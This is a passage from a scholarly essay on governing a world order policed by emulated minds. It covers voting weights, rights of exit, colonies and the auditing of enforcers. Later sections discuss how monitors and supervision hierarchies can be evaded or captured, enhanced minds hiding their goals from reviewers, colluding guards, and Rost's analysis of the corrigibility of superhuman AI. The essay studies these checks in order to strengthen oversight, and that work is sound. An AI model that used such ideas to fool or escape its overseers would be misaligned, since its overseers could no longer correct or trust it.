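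One of the two remedies that Bostrom and Shulman offer is to regulate the creation of minds. This would require inspectors who could look inside any computer large enough to hold a mind. If a world police enforced the rules, its officers would be those inspectors, and they would decide who counted as a lawful voter in the elections meant to control the police.

The other remedy is to change the voting rule. All the copies of one person could share a single vote. This would suit enforcers on short shifts, but it seems unfair to copies who parted twenty years ago and may now have different families, jobs and politics. If the rule made an exception for copies who had changed enough, a faction could edit its copies until they qualified.

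Forethought proposes giving each country in its coalition a fixed share of the votes, however many citizens it has. A country then could not gain votes by copying its citizens or, as Forethought also imagines, by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. The shares would differ between countries because equal shares would also be unfair. With equal shares, around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

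Fixed voting weights stop one country from outvoting the others by copying emulations, but a faction could still copy itself into a majority within a country and then cast all that country's votes. Each country would therefore need its own rule about copies.

Forethought concedes that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate. Suppose two countries start with 100 million people and equal votes, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other doesn't grow. After a century the first has about 724 million people, each with about a seventh of the voting power of a person in the second. If its population doubled every year, as emulations might, each person would have less than a thousandth of that voting power after ten years. Fixed weights would have the same effect whether the new people were refugees, children born for the usual reasons, or people the country's rulers had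 made to win votes, though it would be a serious injustice in the first two cases and no injustice in the last.

People with too many votes rarely give them up willingly. Until 1832, the almost empty hill of Old Sarum sent two members to the British parliament, while Manchester sent none. Reform passed amid riots and fear of revolution, and the House of Lords gave way only after the king agreed to create enough new lords to outvote the opposition. With loyal enforcers, those who held too many votes would have no revolution to fear, and a charter that banned the mass production of voters would also prevent anyone from adding new voters to force a reform through.

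A compromise would be to let the voting weights follow population slowly. If no group's share of the votes could rise by more than a tenth of its current level each decade, a faction starting with 1 per cent would need more than four hundred years to reach a majority, which would give everyone else time to notice and respond. But a group whose share of the world's population had legitimately grown tenfold would also have to wait more than 240 years for its full share of the votes.

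## Whether anyone can leave

People who would have to wait centuries for a fair vote might prefer to leave. They could do this in four ways, which differ in how much of the order they would escape:

- They could move between communities inside the order, from one set of local laws and taxes to another. The same enforcers would have authority in both places.
- A region could secede from the order's ordinary laws and govern itself, while still admitting inspectors and obeying the ban on catastrophic weapons.
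- A region could withdraw altogether, rejecting the ban and turning the inspectors away.
- People could leave for space and settle so far away that the enforcers could not easily follow.

International law lets almost anyone emigrate but forbids most secession. In *The Right of Exit*, Sam (2021) thinks this makes little moral sense, and imagines Texan oil tycoons who renounce their American citizenship to escape a socialist president's taxes. International law would forbid them to take even one square inch of Texas with them, but would require the country to let them leave without it, although the country would lose the same revenue either way. Sam concludes that states which respect human rights should sometimes be free to tax emigrants, and to restrict emigration if taxing them fails.

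A world police would have reason to reverse the law's priorities. A self-governing region that admits inspectors would barely complicate the police's work, but a single biologist who moved somewhere inspectors couldn't go might create a plague.

### What the chance to leave does

In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a bad organisation. People can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit helps the people who leave. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, for example, families who found a chief too demanding joined a band they thought better run. Exit can also help those who stay, because a ruler who fears losing subjects has a reason to treat them well. Montesquieu thought kings had begun to govern more wisely once merchants could send their wealth abroad using bills of exchange. In 1778 the French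 statesman Turgot hoped the chance of refuge in America would force European governments to be just.

A government can also learn from departures that something is wrong, even if nobody dares to complain. In the late 1950s, about 15 in every 1,000 people left Ireland each year. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted an economic plan meant to stop it. East Germany was also losing people, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall. Governments can respond to departures by reforming or by closing the border, and loyal enforcers would make closing the border easier.

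Hirschman did not think more exit was always better. Many Europeans who would have agitated for change at home emigrated to America instead, and a study of Italy before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Rich people can also block a fair tax by threatening to move their money abroad. When they have nowhere to send it, they have to argue their case and are more likely to make concessions. So people who could not leave a world order might work harder to improve it. This would help in an order that its people could correct, but in a captured one the enforcers could ignore them.

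In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues against giving up the option to leave. Somin calls moving to a better-governed place "foot voting" and considers it better in some ways than voting at the polls. One ballot almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study the issues. People choosing where to live have a strong reason to learn about their options because they get what they choose. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, they would have nowhere else to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes an earlier form of this fear in Kant, who expected a universal despotism to end in "the graveyard of freedom" and preferred a federation of free states.

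Somin accepts that people could still vote out a democratic world government, but doubts that it would stay democratic. Somin writes that if it had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 37 per cent. But 37 per cent is roughly the chance that democracy would survive the century (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the chance of dictatorship would be about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but it shows why even a small yearly risk matters when nobody can leave.

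Somin also concedes that a world government might increase foot voting by removing barriers to migration, though it might keep them, since many governments restrict movement within their own borders. This concession is larger than it looks because people's ability to leave is already limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that nobody today can escape the jurisdiction of every state, and that leaving one state requires another that will let you in. Many of the people with the most reason to leave cannot find one. A world order with open internal borders might give them more choice than they have now, although every place would have the same police.

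### Why an order against catastrophe would restrict leaving

An unconditional right to withdraw would defeat the ban for everyone. Anyone who wanted to build a forbidden weapon could withdraw first, and a plague made in a region without inspectors would spread to inspected regions. If the danger is real, the order cannot let any region on Earth reject the ban, even if the region has good reasons to want the police gone.

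Distance makes the problem harder. Suppose a colony ten light-years away starts building forbidden weapons. The news takes ten years to reach Earth. If the order sends a force at once, at a tenth of the speed of light, the force takes another hundred years to arrive:

10 + 10/0.1 = 110 years

If the colony's economy doubled every ten years, it would be about 2,000 times its original size by the time the force arrived. The colonists could also have seen the force set out and had 90 years to prepare, so enforcement of this kind would be close to useless.

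The colony could meanwhile attack Earth. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that any spacecraft able to travel between stars in a reasonable time is itself a weapon of mass destruction. At a tenth of the speed of light, each tonne of spacecraft has a kinetic energy of about

½ × 1,000 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules

This equals about 108 megatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A strict ban on catastrophic weapons might therefore cover the ships people would need to leave.

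*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could stop others from settling space. It might also need to, since anyone who got away could build up a civilisation until it posed a threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the only things such an institution might have to prevent very reliably are extremely destructive capabilities and unauthorised travel to places it does not yet govern. They call this part of their analysis speculative, and it describes what would keep an institution in power, whether or not it deserved that power. They add that departures would probably be harmless once the institution controlled all reachable resources in space. By then, though, people who left would only be moving to another part of its territory.

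A distant colony would be less dangerous if people already lived in many places. *The nutshell kings* (2022) criticises the writer Torres for assuming that our descendants will have weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. It argues that nobody could realistically build such weapons, but does not rule out much smaller ones in a war between planets or stars. If that is right, a hostile colony might wreck the Earth but not a civilisation spread over hundreds of stars. The case for stopping people from leaving would therefore be strongest while nearly everyone lived in one place, and would weaken as they spread out. This supports delaying departures, but a captured order could keep extending the delay, as governments have often done with emergency powers.

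A plague released ten light-years away would kill only the colonists. The order might still want to protect them, especially children born there who never agreed to the risk. But protecting the colonists is a weaker reason to stop people from leaving than protecting everyone else, and it would also justify stopping almost any dangerous expedition.

### Inspectors aboard, or defences at home

The order could let people go on condition that they took inspectors with them. Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the Outer Space Treaty limits states' claims to territory in space, but requires them to oversee private missions and lets owners keep their property there. Existing law therefore already allows something similar, since a state's jurisdiction can travel with a ship. Haqq-Misra would judge any plan for governing settlements around other stars by whether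 it is technically possible, politically feasible and sustainable in the long term.

Emulated inspectors might pass the technical test. A ship could carry their templates as files, and resets could keep their loyalties the same for centuries. If the colony had a receiver and a computer ready, Earth could even send new inspectors by radio, and they would arrive 20 years after a violation instead of 110. But the colonists could turn off the receiver, or tamper with the inspectors once they were running on the colony's hardware.

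The political and long-term problems are worse. Many colonists would be leaving to get away from these police. A colonist who complained about the inspectors to a court on Earth would wait at least 20 years for an answer, and an amendment to the charter would take effect ten years late, so inspectors who could use force would in practice rule the colony. If the colonists had authority over the inspectors instead, they could order them to ignore a weapon. Inspectors who could only observe and report would threaten the colonists much less, but then Earth would need some other way to protect itself.

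It might have enough time to do so. If Earth's telescopes could see an attack being launched, the warning time would be the length of the weapon's journey minus the ten years that light takes:

| Speed of the weapon, as a share of light speed | Journey | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 90 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 99% | 10.1 years | 37 days |

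Ninety years of warning might be enough to build a defence against a slow weapon, but 37 days probably would not be. The figures are optimistic, because *MAD with Aliens?* suggests that an attacker could probably make a probe much harder to detect. Telescopes would also give no warning of dangerous information. If the colonists discovered an easy way to make a bomb or a pathogen, they could broadcast the instructions, which would reach Earth as fast as any news of the discovery.

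Other people would want colonies to be independent because the order might go bad. Suppose any society has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. Under a single order, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of living in one. With five independent societies, the chance that all five become tyrannies is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent. Dispersal is better if the main fear is that everyone will live under tyranny, but worse if one bad society could destroy the other four.

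The colonies might fare worse than the order. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) leaves open whether isolated colonies founded as liberal democracies would stay that way, become dictatorships, or break up into warring states. If many independent groups set off in different directions, coordination among them might also become permanently impossible, which *AGI and Lock-in* counts as itself a form of lock-in.

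Dispersal protects people from a captured order only if they leave before the capture, because the captors would have strong reason to stop anyone from leaving later. Founders who wanted this protection would have to let some people go early, when a hostile colony could do the most harm. They might start with settlements on Mars, which messages from Earth can reach in 3 to 22 minutes and inspectors could reach within months. That would give people more room to live differently, but Mars is too close to be safe from a captured police force. I don't expect any rule about distance to remove the conflict between policing colonies and keeping them safe from captured police.

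### Whether moving inside the order is enough

If people cannot leave the order, its internal borders matter more. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a world of many communities in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, people would be free to form, join and leave communities of any kind, under a framework that kept the peace between them. Nozick did not believe that one society could be best for everybody, and compared people who try to design it to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. People would learn what suited them by trying different communities, which would have to compete for members. The framework would need to restrain only "imperialistic" utopians, who want to force everyone to live one way.

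A world police with a narrow mandate could guard such a framework. Nozick thought a minimal state would be enough to guard it, but the political theorist Chandran Kukathas disagrees. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his objection that the state would have to collect taxes, which communities that produced little surplus might not survive. A world police would cost far more than a minimal state's police, so a monastery or a farming village might have to change its way of life to pay for it.

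Kukathas's own model is a "liberal archipelago", in which a liberal society is the sea and its associations are islands among which people may move (*Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, 2021). According to Baccarini and Perhat's *Living According to Conscience* (2021), he would let each community impose its own rules on its members, however illiberal, provided it does not enslave them or physically force them to stay. He accepts that this leaves children at the mercy of their groups. His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she does not know that she could.

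A world police could copy only part of Kukathas's archipelago, because no single authority controls the archipelago. Communities might keep their own rules, but one power would control what happens between them.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that rights of exit must be "realistic", because a right to leave is useless to someone without the means or knowledge to use it. Baccarini and Perhat give the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but has never heard of any other. Even if she learned of one, she might die on the way there, or arrive without the skills to live decently. Kukathas replies that every choice involves giving something up, and that an employer who raises your pay makes it more expensive for you to resign but does not wrong you. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's community has made all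 her alternatives miserable through its own practices, which a pay rise does not do. This seems right, so we can infer little from Fatima's contentment about whether someone less contented could leave.

The political theorist William Galston lists four conditions for a meaningful right to leave. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be able to take part in another way of life. Okin also asked why unhappy members should have to be the ones who leave. A woman who loves her church, for example, might prefer to stay and have a say in running it.

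An order that tried to meet Galston's conditions would need to look into schools and families everywhere, which would take its enforcers far beyond preventing catastrophe. If it did nothing, the people who most needed to leave would be the least able to. A civilian agency with no power to search or arrest could do much of this work in place of the enforcers. It could pay for journeys, run places that had to admit anyone who arrived, and make sure every young adult heard about both. Courts could deal with communities that locked people in.

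Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it, which would give such people somewhere to go. Somin doubts that this variety would last, because central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power, often during crises. Even if it did last, people who moved between regions would have different judges, taxes and schools but the same world police. Moving would therefore protect them against a bad regional government but give them almost no protection against bad enforcers.

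The order could reduce this weakness by letting each region choose among enforcers copied from several independently supplied templates. People could then move away from enforcers they distrusted, and steady departures from the regions using one template would be a warning about that template. But people still could not escape whoever commanded all the enforcers.

### Residents who need someone else to move them

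A human who wants to leave can at least walk to the border, but an emulated resident runs on a computer, often someone else's, and can leave only if the operator sends the file. The operator must stop the emulation, transmit its complete state to a new host, and delete every copy left behind. If the operator leaves the original running, one person who remembers asking to leave is on the new host and another is still on the old one.

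A stored copy is almost as bad, because the operator can start it at any time. The loyalty tests in *AGI and Lock-in* include holding thousands of separate conversations with copies of one person, drugging some copies and keeping others in chosen surroundings for years. A hostile operator could use the same methods to learn the names of an emigrant's friends. The operator could also threaten to hurt the copy unless the emigrant kept quiet, much as governments have long punished exiles through the relatives they left behind.

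An operator can show that it has erased a particular file, but it cannot prove that it never made another copy. Residents therefore need protection before they want to leave. They could choose hosts who did not also govern them, or run on hardware that kept their files encrypted and would not start a copy without their consent. Residents would also want several backups in case of accidents, but each backup is another copy that someone might keep.

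Operators could also prevent residents from wanting to leave, by deleting their memories of other communities or editing them to be content. An edited resident would then resemble Fatima, who has not rejected her life and is therefore free in Kukathas's view. Kukathas could reasonably answer that editing someone's mind is physical coercion, which he forbids. But enforcing that rule would again require inspectors who could look inside people's minds.

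If operators did honour requests to leave, emigration would be extremely easy. An emulation could move to another continent in the time it took to send a file, and a community could lose most of its members in a day. Hirschman argued that a state cannot exist if its citizens can leave with almost no difficulty and do so whenever they are dissatisfied. Even well-meaning communities might therefore want a notice period or an exit tax of the kind Sam defends. An emulation could also travel to a colony ten light-years away as a radio signal, provided someone there was willing to receive and run it. To prevent this, the enforcers would have to control every transmitter powerful enough to send a mind to another star.

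## Who can audit the enforcers

Enforcers who guarded every transmitter and looked inside every large computer would know far more about everyone else than anyone knew about them. Residents who could not leave would need somebody to check what the enforcers did. Checking an armed force takes four powers:

- The power to see: auditors can enter any site, read any record and question any enforcer without asking the commanders first.
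- The power to demand reasons: commanders have to explain a decision, with their evidence, to somebody who can reject the explanation.
- The power to publish: auditors can tell the public what they found without anyone's permission.
- The power to stop or punish: somebody can halt an operation, free a prisoner or dismiss a commander because of what the auditors found.

Commanders can ignore auditors who see everything but can't publish it or act on it. Auditors who can publish but have no access to operations can report only rumours, and those who can halt operations without hearing the reasons for them will often halt the wrong ones.

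Founding states would have the most technical knowledge, but they would be auditing a force they command. Courts are good at demanding reasons, but they usually can't act until somebody brings a case. Elected bodies can dismiss commanders and cut budgets, though Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check secret military and intelligence work. Residents know what enforcers did to them, but not how often it happens to others. Independent emulations could read records as fast as the enforcers produced them, but whoever chose those emulations might choose badly.

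It would therefore make sense to divide the powers. Residents could bring complaints, independent emulations could examine records, courts could demand reasons, elected bodies could dismiss commanders, and all of them could publish. The power to stop operations needs more care, because a smuggler would want to use it. If any one of five auditors could halt the whole force, a smuggler with a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each auditor would have a 41 per cent chance of halting it (1 − 0.9⁵). If halting it took three of the five, the chance would fall below 1 per cent, provided the auditors' weaknesses were independent. A single auditor could still be allowed to halt one raid or free one prisoner, since a mistake there would do much less harm.

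### Who guards the guards

Auditors can be corrupt too, so they may seem to need auditors of their own, and so on without end. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal with a character in Plato's *Republic* who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

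Hurwicz agrees with neither of them. He counts a rule as successfully enforced when people find breaking it less attractive than obeying it. The chain of guards can therefore end at any level where the people on duty have good enough reasons to do their job honestly. He describes several ways this can happen:

- Some punishments need no guard, such as the spikes at a car park exit that slash the tyres of anyone driving out the wrong way.
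- Some people have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and enough power or respect to discipline the guards below them. Hurwicz calls them intervenors and thinks they may be rare.
- Voters can act as the top level of guardians. The police protect them, and they can remove the officials who supervise the police.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.
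- Ambition can do the work of honesty. In one agency, officials took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and advanced their own careers.

Some of these would work better with emulations than with people. Hardware that requires keys from several parties to start a template resembles the spikes, and founders who search for a template of exceptional integrity are looking for an intervenor they can copy. Ambition would work less well, because a copy that will exist for one day has no career to advance. The auditors who run stings would therefore have to be people, or emulations who expect to exist long enough to be promoted.

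The three guards in the circle could agree to share the treasure, a weakness that Hurwicz does not discuss. Copies of one template would find this especially easy, since each could guess what the others were thinking. Hurwicz does note that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in staying honest when everyone else is cheating, so a circle of guards might settle into general corruption as firmly as into general honesty. Guards from different templates, with different employers, would be less likely to collude.

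Voters are the most promising final auditors, because bad policing harms them and so gives them a reason to stop it. But Hurwicz assumes that an official who loses an election leaves office, and enforcers loyal to a dismissed commander could ignore the result.

### People with no standing

Shulman's joint monitoring teams are partly an audit scheme. Every lineage in the coalition can see what the team sees, and any member can publish an alarm. The scheme reveals much less about the reasons for decisions, because messages short enough to exclude hidden codes are also too short to explain a decision. It also leaves punishment to the coalition, and outsiders have nobody on the team to raise an alarm for them.

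Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was in roughly that position. He was on a UN Security Council committee's list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and European authorities had kept his assets frozen since October 2001. According to the European Court of Justice's *September 2008 ECJ Decision in Kadi* (2008), someone on the list could ask to be removed but could not argue his own case, and only his government could comment on the request. The committee did not have to show him the evidence or give reasons for refusing. It decided by consensus, so any one member could keep him on the list.

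The states on the committee could watch one another very well, but Kadi had none of the four powers. The court annulled the European regulation as it applied to him because the authorities had told neither him nor the judges what the evidence was. It accepted that the authorities could not warn people before freezing their money, because those people would move it, and that some evidence might have to stay secret. But the authorities had to give him their grounds as soon as possible afterwards, and judges had to find ways to protect secret sources while still giving him a fair hearing. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct their procedure, and acknowledged that the freeze might turn out to be justified.

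The European Court of Justice could intervene only because the Security Council depended on others to carry out its decisions. The court reviewed the European law that put the UN resolution into effect, not the resolution itself. A world police would act directly, so there would be no local law for a local court to annul. The charter would therefore have to give courts authority over the enforcers themselves.

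The Security Council responded to criticism of this kind by creating an Ombudsperson in December 2009. Someone on the list can ask this official to investigate, meet them and make a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee votes to reject it within 60 days or a member refers the case to the Council, so one state can no longer keep a person on the list by itself. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case.

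A March 2024 report counted 100 completed cases, 70 of which ended with the name being removed from the list (United Nations 2024). People with good cases are more likely to apply, and some may have changed their ways since the committee listed them, so this does not mean that 70 per cent of the names were listed by mistake. But the committee had kept the removed names on the list until somebody independent reviewed them.

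The office still has serious limits. It covers only this one list, which the committee still uses. The committee removed seven entries from it in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). The Ombudsperson's full reports are confidential, and governments decide how much secret evidence to share. The post also stood empty for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, which shows how easily those who appoint an auditor can silence one. The office is also slow, having completed 108 cases by September 2024, or about eight a year, according to a second United Nations (2024) report. At that rate, reviewing the 10,000 innocent suspects that a very accurate worldwide screening test might produce would take more than a thousand years. Emulated investigators could work through them much faster, which is one of the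 better reasons to have emulations working for the auditors.

### Inspectors who also worked for a government

Auditors with plenty of access can misuse it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and equipment, and some gave it intelligence. Among other successes, it traced imports of the material used to grow bacteria, which helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

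Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Press reports in March said that American technicians had hidden antennas in the radio relays that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, so that US intelligence could listen to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM was used to help choose the targets. Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years.

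Iraq had also used the accusation as an excuse to obstruct inspectors who were looking for real weapons. The scandal made the excuse far more persuasive, so it harmed the inspections as well as Iraq. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors.

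Shulman's resets would have prevented some of this, since an inspector who forgets everything cannot report to a spy agency afterwards. They would not have dealt with the antennas, because that leak was in the equipment, not anyone's memory. A state that lets joint teams in would need to be able to take their hardware apart, or at least pick machines at random to take apart and admit the rest.

If an auditor of the enforcers came from a founding state and could read every inspection record, they would learn the military secrets of every other state. To reduce this risk, the charter could require auditors from at least two rival blocs to open a record together, and could let the inspected state see who had opened it.

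### Checks that fail together

An order might have courts, elections and independent inspectors and still lose all of them at once. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines this danger for an AI far more capable than any human institution. Rost gives the AI a limited public job, such as verifying a treaty, and assumes that it tries to do the job. Governments can legally override it and must periodically renew its authority. Rost assesses this arrangement on six dimensions:

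| Dimension | Question | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the AI have a right to govern? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it answer and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
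| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however people built the arrangement. Subsidiarity, for example, fails because people always have a reason to hand one more task to an AI that is better at everything.

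Rost's most useful claim for auditing is that when one check is weak, others can still work, but only if overseers can judge performance. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, and politicians can replace the governor when the term ends. These checks work because legislators and their advisers know enough economics to judge the bank's performance. If overseers cannot judge performance, they learn nothing from disclosure, cannot assess explanations, and do not know when to impose a penalty. Legitimacy and non-domination also fail, because people cannot accept or contest reasons they cannot follow.

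A critic could say that Rost reached this result by applying standards made for human governments to a superhuman AI. Rost replies that the same six dimensions give mixed results for existing institutions. The reply shows that the test can be passed, but someone who cares only about good outcomes could still reject the standards.

Rost's argument is about AI and only partly applies to enforcers who are ordinary emulations. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. A diligent reader can follow a human judge's 200-page opinion because reader and judge have the same kind of mind. People could likewise understand an unenhanced emulation's reasons and object to bad ones. The two failures that Rost thinks need new theory would therefore mostly disappear, but there would still be pressure to give a capable police force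 more tasks and a risk in relying on a single institution.

Overseers would lack time. A million enforcers working eight-hour shifts would produce eight million hours of recordings a day, which would take a million full-time human auditors to watch. If enforcers ran a thousand times faster than people, they could fit three months of planning a coup into a little over two hours, and a court that met the next morning would be too late. These problems are easier to remedy than incomprehensible reasoning. The charter could forbid enforcers to run faster than their auditors, except while pursuing someone running even faster, and elected bodies could employ fast emulations of their own.

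Separate checks could also fail together if they relied on the same records. If the courts, the parliament and residents' lawyers all read one log kept by the enforcers' own technicians, a single forgery would deceive them all. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of how governments use AI, automatic alerts to oversight bodies when a system behaves suspiciously, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. An order enforced by emulations would also benefit from separate record-keepers, such as the owners of the buildings that enforcers search.

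An enforcer witnesses whatever her commanders order, but she could report them only before the end of her shift, when a reset erases her memory. The charter could let any enforcer call an auditor directly and forbid operators to reset her until the auditor had heard her. Auditors might also keep a random sample of enforcers' final states, encrypted so that only a court could open them. This would weaken the promise that inspectors will forget what they see, which persuades countries to admit them, so the court would need good evidence of abuse before it opened one.

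Auditors could also use saved states to run a test that is impossible with human police. They could restart a copy of an enforcer from the moment before an arrest, change one fact, such as the suspect's religion, and see whether the copy still makes the arrest. The volunteer would have to agree to such tests before being scanned.

### Weaker minds supervising stronger ones

Founders might alter the enforcers' minds. If they made the enforcers much more intelligent, Rost's problem would return in full. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses a possible answer, which he calls "institution design".

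Bostrom starts with a group of emulations whose motives are good, and worries that making them cleverer might corrupt them. The group would therefore give each enhancement to only a few members at first. A panel of members without the enhancement would study the results, and the others would receive it only if the panel found no corruption. If it did, the enhanced members would get no further enhancements and take no part in important decisions. They probably couldn't seize control, because they would be a small minority. Keeping each enhancement small would ensure that the reviewers were never much less capable than the minds they reviewed.

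The panel's tests are the weak point, because the panel can check them only on existing minds but must then use them on smarter ones. An enhanced emulation might also hide its goals while the panel is watching. Bostrom suggests long trials, continuous testing, and keeping some of the original members as reviewers through many rounds of enhancement. These measures take time, which a project in a close race might not have.

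He also imagines a permanent hierarchy with one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on upwards. The supervisors add at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

times the number of workers, so full supervision at most doubles the cost. Each supervisor can record everything their subordinates say and do, stage fake conspiracies to test them, and pause, delete or revert them, while remaining invisible behind one-way glass. Bostrom thinks such advantages might let each layer control a somewhat cleverer layer below. He compares the result to a North Korean labour camp. To make it less cruel, he would use volunteers who could withdraw at any time, give them comfortable surroundings, and store any emulations that the system stopped running so that they could live under better conditions later.

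The hierarchy might protect well against clever subordinates, but not against the people at the top. Bostrom notes that a few humans might control the whole system. Subordinates who cannot see their supervisors cannot report them, so the hierarchy would be close to ideal for those few humans to capture the world order.

A chain of supervisors might not keep even honest commanders well informed. If each supervisor oversaw two subordinates, a million enforcers would need about twenty layers of supervisors. If each layer noticed and passed on 95 per cent of the abuses reported to it, only about 36 per cent would reach the top (0.95²⁰). Outside auditors should therefore be able to inspect any layer, and enforcers at any layer should be able to contact them directly. Bostrom is unsure that institution design would work, and warns that the extra parts might create new ways to fail.

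The panel of unenhanced reviewers is more useful than the hierarchy. A world order could put the panel under the auditors' control, so that nobody could enhance the rest of the enforcers until people outside the police had examined the first few enhanced ones. Not enhancing the enforcers at all would be safer still, since citizens may value a police force they can understand more than a cleverer one.

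### How many actions an auditor must check

Auditors who could not watch everything could check a random sample. If a proportion p of the enforcers' actions are abusive, and an auditor checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one abuse is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one abuse, an auditor needs to check roughly 3/p actions, where p is the fraction of actions that are abusive. That means about 3,000 checks if one action in 1,000 is abusive, and about 300,000 if the rate is one in 100,000.

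The number of checks needed to find abuse is small even for such a large force, because it depends on how common abuse is, not on how many actions the enforcers take. But an auditor who finds nothing wrong in 3,000 checks can be fairly confident only that fewer than one action in 1,000 is abusive. A force that takes ten million actions a day could still be abusing thousands of people every day.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise abuse whenever they see it. If they recognise only half of the cases, they need twice as many checks:

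| Share of actions that are abusive | Checks needed if auditors recognise every abuse | If they recognise half | If they recognise 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 30 million |

Auditors copied from the enforcers' own template would add little, mainly because they would share the enforcers' errors of judgment. If the template mistakes nervousness for guilt, enforcers will arrest nervous people, and auditors with the same mind will read the reports and approve. They would have almost no chance of recognising that kind of abuse, no matter how many auditors there were or how often they checked. They might also feel loyal to officers who are nearly identical to them. They could still catch slips, such as a raid on the wrong address, and notice that an enforcer had changed since her last reset.

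The enforcers' similarity would help auditors from other templates in one way, because an abuse that came from the character of the enforcers' template would recur whenever the same situation did. If the auditors found one bad arrest of a nervous suspect, they could search the records for every similar arrest, or put a fresh copy of the enforcer in the same situation and watch what it did.

Random checks are a poor defence against rare and disastrous actions. An order to surround a parliament might be one action among billions, and a random sample would catch it too late to save the parliament. Auditors would have to examine every action of certain kinds, such as detentions, changes to templates and new standing orders. For everything else, somebody outside the police should draw the sample, and only after the enforcers have recorded what they did. Otherwise commanders could confine abuses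 to actions they knew would not be checked.

### What the auditors may not publish

Some of what auditors saw would be dangerous to reveal. Other people might learn how to make a plague from a report that explained exactly why a laboratory was making one. Inspection schedules would help smugglers, and recordings from people's homes would humiliate the residents. Commanders who wanted to hide an abuse would also say the evidence was dangerous to reveal.

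Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare three kinds of monitoring in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Surveillance from above tends to lead to abuse. If everyone can also watch the watchers, abuse is easier to restrain, but nobody has any privacy. They prefer the third kind, an automatic network that reveals information to humans only when it meets criteria that everyone has agreed in advance. Their example is ThinThread, a system that William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and officials could read it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

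The agency could do this because the protections were part of a secret system that it controlled. Peterson and colleagues argue that the design of any such network must be open so that people have reason to trust it. The design can be public without revealing what the network has found. They also describe seL4, an operating system core that has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a deliberate attack by experts. An outsider can check such a proof without trusting whoever wrote the program, but the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. The hidden antennas in Iraq show that this assumption can be wrong.

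If everyone can study the design of a powerful defence system, one side may build it first, and rivals who fear this may attack early. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and see no simple answer, but suggest that all parties deploy the system at the same moment. A world order policed by copies could publish the program that protects and runs the emulations but keep the templates secret, since smugglers could rehearse their lies on a stolen template.

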